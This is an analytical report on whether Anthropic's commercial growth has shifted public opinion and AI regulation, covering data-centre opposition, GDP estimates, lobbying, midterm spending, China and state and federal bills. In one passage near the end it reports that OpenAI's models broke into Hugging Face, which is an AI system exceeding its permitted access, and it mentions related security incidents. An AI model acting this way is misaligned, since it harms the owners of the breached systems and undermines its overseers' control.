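Local opposition to data centres can affect an AI company even if its customers don't change their minds. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. The most common reasons people gave were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard (2026). Anthropic tells investors that this opposition has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions" and warns that regulators may respond with new requirements or charges.

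Because demand for Claude exceeds Anthropic's compute, the company can replace a customer who leaves. But if a data centre opens late, Anthropic can't sell the capacity it would have provided. Rolfes explains that the company must then limit use, make new customers wait or buy scarcer compute elsewhere, probably at a higher price. Anthropic has some protection because it buys compute from several suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

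Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, if opponents delayed a data centre that would have supplied it with $1 billion of compute a quarter, it would lose roughly $2.1 billion of revenue, or 12% of its third-quarter total. If it instead replaced that compute at a 50% higher price, it would pay an extra $500 million, almost as much as its third-quarter operating loss.

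Anthropic could also move chips from research to customers, since research and training take most of its compute. This would protect its sales but slow the development of its next model. People who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills could therefore slow AI development, even if they have no view on how dangerous AI is. The effect would be smaller if the developer built the data centre in another town. A company whose data centres went ahead could also gain on its rivals.

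Nobody can yet separate the cost of opposition from the cost of other delays. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter, but its sales were also growing faster than suppliers could build. Rolfes also lists slow grid connections and construction problems as reasons for late openings. A good estimate would start with a record of which projects local opponents blocked or delayed, for how long, and what the companies paid for compute in the meantime.

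### Does growth itself increase concern?

Jobs are the most plausible link between AI revenue and public concern. AI companies earn more when employers use their models for work that people used to do. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by seven percentage points between 2024 and 2026, and among people under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. But people may expect job losses because of news coverage or a weak job market, without having seen AI replace anyone.

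Growth also leads companies to order more compute, and the data centres that house it use a lot of electricity. People who fear higher bills are therefore reacting to a real consequence of growth, even if AI isn't the main reason their own bills have risen. Pollsters could test whether new data centres increase concern about AI more generally by comparing opinions in places that get one with opinions in similar places that don't.

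The concentration of wealth may matter too. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 55% of people who believe AI will benefit everyone economically are optimistic about its long-term effects, while 69% of those who doubt this are pessimistic. However, some people may doubt it because they already dislike AI, so the poll doesn't show which belief came first. Anthropic's founders have become multibillionaires in a few years, which makes it harder to persuade people that everyone will share the gains. The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth might help, if people know about them.

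But familiarity with AI should reduce public concern. In an earlier YouGov poll, 17% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. In March 2026, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects, according to YouGov (2026). If new users became as positive as existing ones, growing use would gradually make the public less worried.

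Public concern about AI has grown even as more people use it. Weekly use of AI rose by 13 percentage points between early 2025 and May 2026. If the new users had adopted the views of existing users, the share of the public expecting a negative effect would have fallen by about four points. But over most of that period, the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good rose by 11 points. Either using AI doesn't reassure people much, or something else worried them more than using it reassured them.

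Using AI more does not always make people more comfortable with it, and young adults are the clearest example. They use AI more than older people do, yet the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, according to Tynes, in *Pew*. Attitudes can also worsen after a period of improvement. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in a Bentley University and Gallup survey, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% after two years of improving attitudes.

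The difference between users' and non-users' views of AI may come mostly from who chooses to use it. Someone who thinks AI is harmful is less likely to try it, and may still dislike it after an employer makes them use it. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could ask the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, and compare those who chose to use it with those whose employers required it.

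## Does commercial success change what policymakers do?

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was no more than about $1 billion. By December 2026, that revenue had passed $80 billion, and members of Congress were proposing to let the federal government block dangerous models. The continued push for strict rules suggests that commercial success does not by itself make policymakers more lenient.

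Commercial success could still influence policymakers in less obvious ways. Governments may hesitate to slow an industry that supports growth and tax revenue, and richer companies can spend more on lobbying and elections. Officials may also fear that limits on AI would help China, and they often depend on the companies to explain what new models can do.

### How much US growth comes from AI investment?

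A president who expects AI investment to keep jobs and share prices up has a reason to reject rules that might discourage it. Economists disagree widely about how much this investment adds to growth, mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. GDP counts only domestic production, so if a company buys $100 million of computers and $90 million goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $10 million.

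The Harvard economist Jason Furman suggested that investment in technology and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, notes that others put the share far lower because so much of the technology is imported.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, adds up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the note's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1% annualised growth, or about 35%. Without the 0.45-point deduction for net imports of computers and parts, the share would have been about 56%. Both figures include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI, so AI's true share is probably lower.

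By the third quarter, the contribution to growth had fallen almost to zero on one measure. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison excludes data centre construction, which relies much more on American workers and suppliers.

These calculations show where growth came from, but not how the economy would have done without AI. Some of the money and workers might have gone to other industries. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) tried to estimate the difference AI made, using a model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which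 leaves about 0.3% of GDP. The model also allows for knock-on effects, such as higher interest rates that discourage house building, and the final estimate is still about 0.3%.

| Estimate | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Furman's earlier estimate, technology and software investment | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth |
| Soto and colleagues, after subtracting net imports | Q1 2026 | About 35% of growth |
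| Econbrowser, computers and software minus related imports | Q3 2026 | Close to zero |
| Furman's simulation, data centres and equipment | Mid-2024 to Q3 2026 | GDP about 0.3% higher |
| Furman's simulation, including the rise in AI shares | Mid-2024 to Q3 2026 | GDP about 0.6% higher |

Furman concludes that the rise in share prices has mattered more than data-centre construction. Construction alone lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, while the two together lowered it by about 0.3. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. A government would find that unwelcome, but it would be much milder than a recession. A rule that slowed the training of new models would probably harm the economy less, since companies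 would still need data centres to serve their customers.

State budgets also gain when people sell AI shares. Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about $280 million of stock in the November listing. If they all paid California's top income tax rate of 13.3% on the full amount, the state would collect about $260 million. That is a small part of a general budget of more than $200 billion a year, but thousands of employees also have shares to sell.

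Politicians mention the economy when they reject AI rules. Newsom's 2024 veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But Trump had cancelled President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in January 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion. The boom may have strengthened his opposition to regulation, but it came too late to explain its origin.

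Places with a lot of AI investment don't always elect candidates who favour the industry, either. Texas and Ohio are centres of data-centre construction, and Democrats who campaigned on unease about it won major races in both states in November 2026, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Democrats did well across the country that night, so data centres may not have decided either race. Governments can also welcome the investment while making the industry pay more of its costs. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect other electricity customers from the cost of supplying data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

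### What does the lobbying money buy?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The group puts the companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

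The quarterly lobbying total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI is uncertain. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) puts it at $7.5 million, but the filings it lists add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any of the three, but Meta also has large social media businesses to defend.

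These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent about 12 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue that quarter, and OpenAI about 15 cents. If Anthropic had spent as many dollars on lobbying in 2023 as it does at its current rate, that would have taken a fifth of its revenue. The companies have grown enough that money no longer limits how much they lobby.

More lobbying doesn't always mean pressure for weaker rules. Anthropic supports several kinds of regulation, including controls on chip exports, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Infobae reports that OpenAI's lobbying covered safety oversight, cybersecurity tests and legal protection for rivals who share information. OpenAI could want that protection to make cooperation on safety easier,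 to help write convenient rules, or both.

The best evidence that lobbying changed a decision concerns Nvidia, which earns its money from the AI boom but is not a frontier AI company. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump.

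Trump had another reason to agree, since he announced that the government would take 25% of the sales revenue. Even so, the government made the specific change Huang had asked for. Anthropic had argued for strict export controls and lost, which suggests that access to the president mattered more than how fast a company was growing.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two groups of political committees spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and its donors included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules, and its donors included Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

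The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report published shortly after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |

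Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated from election filings that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores lost in June, even though AI money spent in support was nearly twice the amount spent in opposition. The opposition's attacks may still have hurt the campaign.

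The victory then led some of Leading the Future's donors to stop giving. The group had announced commitments of $140 million at the start of the campaign. Brockman had already given $25 million, but he cancelled a second donation of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected. The company's employees, many of whom own shares, therefore limited how much one of its leaders spent against regulation. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that there would be no more donations.

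The committee also backed candidates who turned out to disagree with it, including Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, a linked committee supported the Republican senator Darline Graham in the final weeks of the race, but Graham lost. NDTV Profit puts the spending on that race at more than $4.1 million, while Miller and colleagues put it at $4.8 million.

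Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. It also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who later helped draft one of the strictest federal proposals. Public First probably chose these candidates because they already cared about AI safety, so their later votes for regulation won't show that the donations changed their minds. The money may matter more by affecting who gets elected to Congress.

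To test whether donations change votes, researchers would need votes on which lawmakers disagreed, and Congress has held few of these on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State legislatures and city councils offer more votes to study. Researchers could compare how the same politicians voted before and after a donation, or before and after a data centre opened in their district.

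Opponents of regulation also need less influence than its supporters. A new law must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and a small group can stop it at any of those points. A committee that had won over only a few senators could therefore block a bill before it reached a vote, so researchers would have no vote to study.

### Rivalry with China

Officials who believe that the leading country in AI will have a lasting military and economic advantage will resist any limit that applies only at home. Their fear of falling behind doesn't depend on revenue, since governments also race to build weapons that earn nothing. But commercial success makes leading in AI look more valuable, and it gives companies an argument that appeals to people who wouldn't otherwise care about their profits.

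Trump used this argument the day after Amodei published his September essay calling for pacing. He played down calls to intervene, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

China's government rejected the essay too, mainly because Amodei had asked not only for cooperation but also for continued limits on chip sales to China. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI.

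Neither reply shows that China opposes all limits. The head of its Ministry of State Security recently called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants a global framework for governing AI. In Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, Guo also asked all parties to develop AI together for everyone's benefit. But Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Los Angeles Times that it isn't clear to Beijing what cooperation on safety would involve if the United States wants China's help while denying it advanced chips.

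In the H200 decision, the Trump administration put a large company's sales ahead of rivalry with China. A government that put the race first would have kept the chips from Chinese developers. By May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. An official could reply that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, but the same official can't easily argue that a few months' delay at home would give China the lead.

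The policy began to change in November 2026. Members of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls, and the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia's wealth didn't prevent these changes, though it was still one of the world's most valuable companies.

### Relying on the companies' expertise

Officials usually learn what a new frontier model can do from its developer or from testers the developer has given access. The company can influence what officials learn by choosing what to measure and report, as it can with published safety tests.

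In the clearest case, officials became more cautious. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change in the administration's attitude after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. The government later kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and official concerns delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic's announcement therefore helped bring about restrictions that cost it sales.

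Company expertise also shaped the agreement that Trump reached with AI companies on 29 September, hours after he promised not to stifle the technology. Amodei, Brockman, Musk and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal safety controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results.

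The agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it. If each company chooses its own auditor, it can choose a lenient one. Anthropic's June proposal was meant to prevent this.

Trump's position had still shifted a little. The agreement says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, which is hard to reconcile with a promise never to support restrictions. The summer's security incidents, public opposition to data centres and the coming election explain that change better than growing revenue, which should have made Trump less willing to discuss limits. The government also hasn't relied entirely on trust, as the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy.

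Congress also depends on the industry for expertise. Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI in 2023 and invited technology leaders to advise them. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper said the group had achieved too little, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. A new bipartisan group of House members plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI accidents. Those contacts may be the only people who know what happened, and some will work for the company responsible. Evaluators with their own access to the models would give lawmakers a second opinion.

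### How decisions changed as revenue grew

The next table sets the main decisions beside Anthropic's run-rate revenue.

| Date | Decision | Direction | Anthropic's run rate at about that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Looser | No more than about $1 billion |
| July 2025 | Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI rules | Keeps state rules | $5 billion |
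| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Stricter | $5 billion |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes delaying parts of the AI Act | Looser | Below $9 billion |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a challenge to state AI laws | Looser | $9 billion |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Stricter | $9 billion |
| September 2026 | Trump rejects a slowdown, then signs the voluntary agreement | Mixed | $71 billion |
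| December 2026 | Three proposals for federal regulation of frontier AI | Stricter, if passed | Above $80 billion |

Governments moved both toward and away from stricter AI rules while revenue rose, as companies did in their own safety decisions. In December 2025, New York tightened its rules and Trump ordered a challenge to state laws.

### California and New York

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could also be dangerous.

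A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The bill left out the shutdown and audit requirements. Anthropic supported it.

The two bills fit more than one explanation. The governor approved a safety law even after AI companies had grown quickly, so their success didn't make regulation impossible. But the law mostly required what the leading companies had already promised to do. The industry's opposition in 2024 may have led to a weaker law in 2025. The advice Newsom requested from a group of academics after the veto may also have contributed, since they favoured openness over detailed controls.

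New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks. Companies find these rules relatively easy to accept because each writes its own framework. CSIS also notes that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, when it earned far less. A licence would let a government refuse permission, while a published framework mainly lets outsiders check whether a company follows its own commitments.

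### Attempts to override state laws

A company that sells the same model in every state would rather follow one federal law than 50 state laws. That is a reasonable objection to state rules, but if federal law overrides them before Congress agrees on a replacement, the company may face no rules.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The *Financial Times* had reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, some of the richest companies in the world, supported the ban. Governors of both parties had defended their states' powers, and many people saw the ban as a threat to child safety laws.

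Trump tried another way on 11 December 2025, with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. Members of Congress have since introduced some bills to cancel the order and others to write its aims into law, according to LegisLetter's *AI Regulation*.

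The next attempt to override state laws offered a federal framework in return. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The override would apply to laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

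By November, Trahan was rewriting a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. The federal proposals had moved from removing state rules for ten years without replacing them, to removing some for three years in exchange for federal rules, to keeping the stricter state rules. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew about sixteenfold over the same period.

### Europe's delay

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into products such as machinery. Technical standards weren't ready, and the Commission wanted to make European businesses more competitive. Companies including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral had asked for a pause that summer.

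Europe earns little from frontier models, so European leaders' worry about falling behind explains the delay better than a wish to protect a successful industry. The delay also left in place the separate rules for the most capable models, which had begun to apply in August 2025 and most directly concern companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three federal proposals

Congress has introduced many AI bills and passed few. POGO cites a count of at least 99 in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the three leading proposals for frontier AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

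| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | More incident reporting, with audits of companies that use AI to build new models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause to others, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

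The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the pacing that Amodei asked for. The draft would also expose Anthropic to lawsuits and give officials power over its research, so the similarity alone doesn't show that the company captured the drafters.

The timing suggests that security incidents and elections were the main influences on policymakers. On 23 July, days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two House members introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI, according to The Framework (2026). In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. All three leading proposals reached their current form after these events.

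Commercial success may have contributed indirectly, because revenue helped pay for the more capable models that caused the accidents and the data centres that angered voters. A company that grows fast enough to alarm the public can bring regulation on itself, even as it gains more money to oppose that regulation.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still disagree about which ideas to include and whether to override state rules. Bills that don't pass by early January expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

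Democrats will then have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans, assuming every member voted. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, told WFTV he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, so Democrats may be able to get four Republican votes in the Senate. They are much less likely to persuade 31 House Republicans to defy Trump.

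Even if a bill passes, it might take effect late. Transformer reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after signing. If Trump signed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. By then, a company that released three frontier models a year would have released four or five more.
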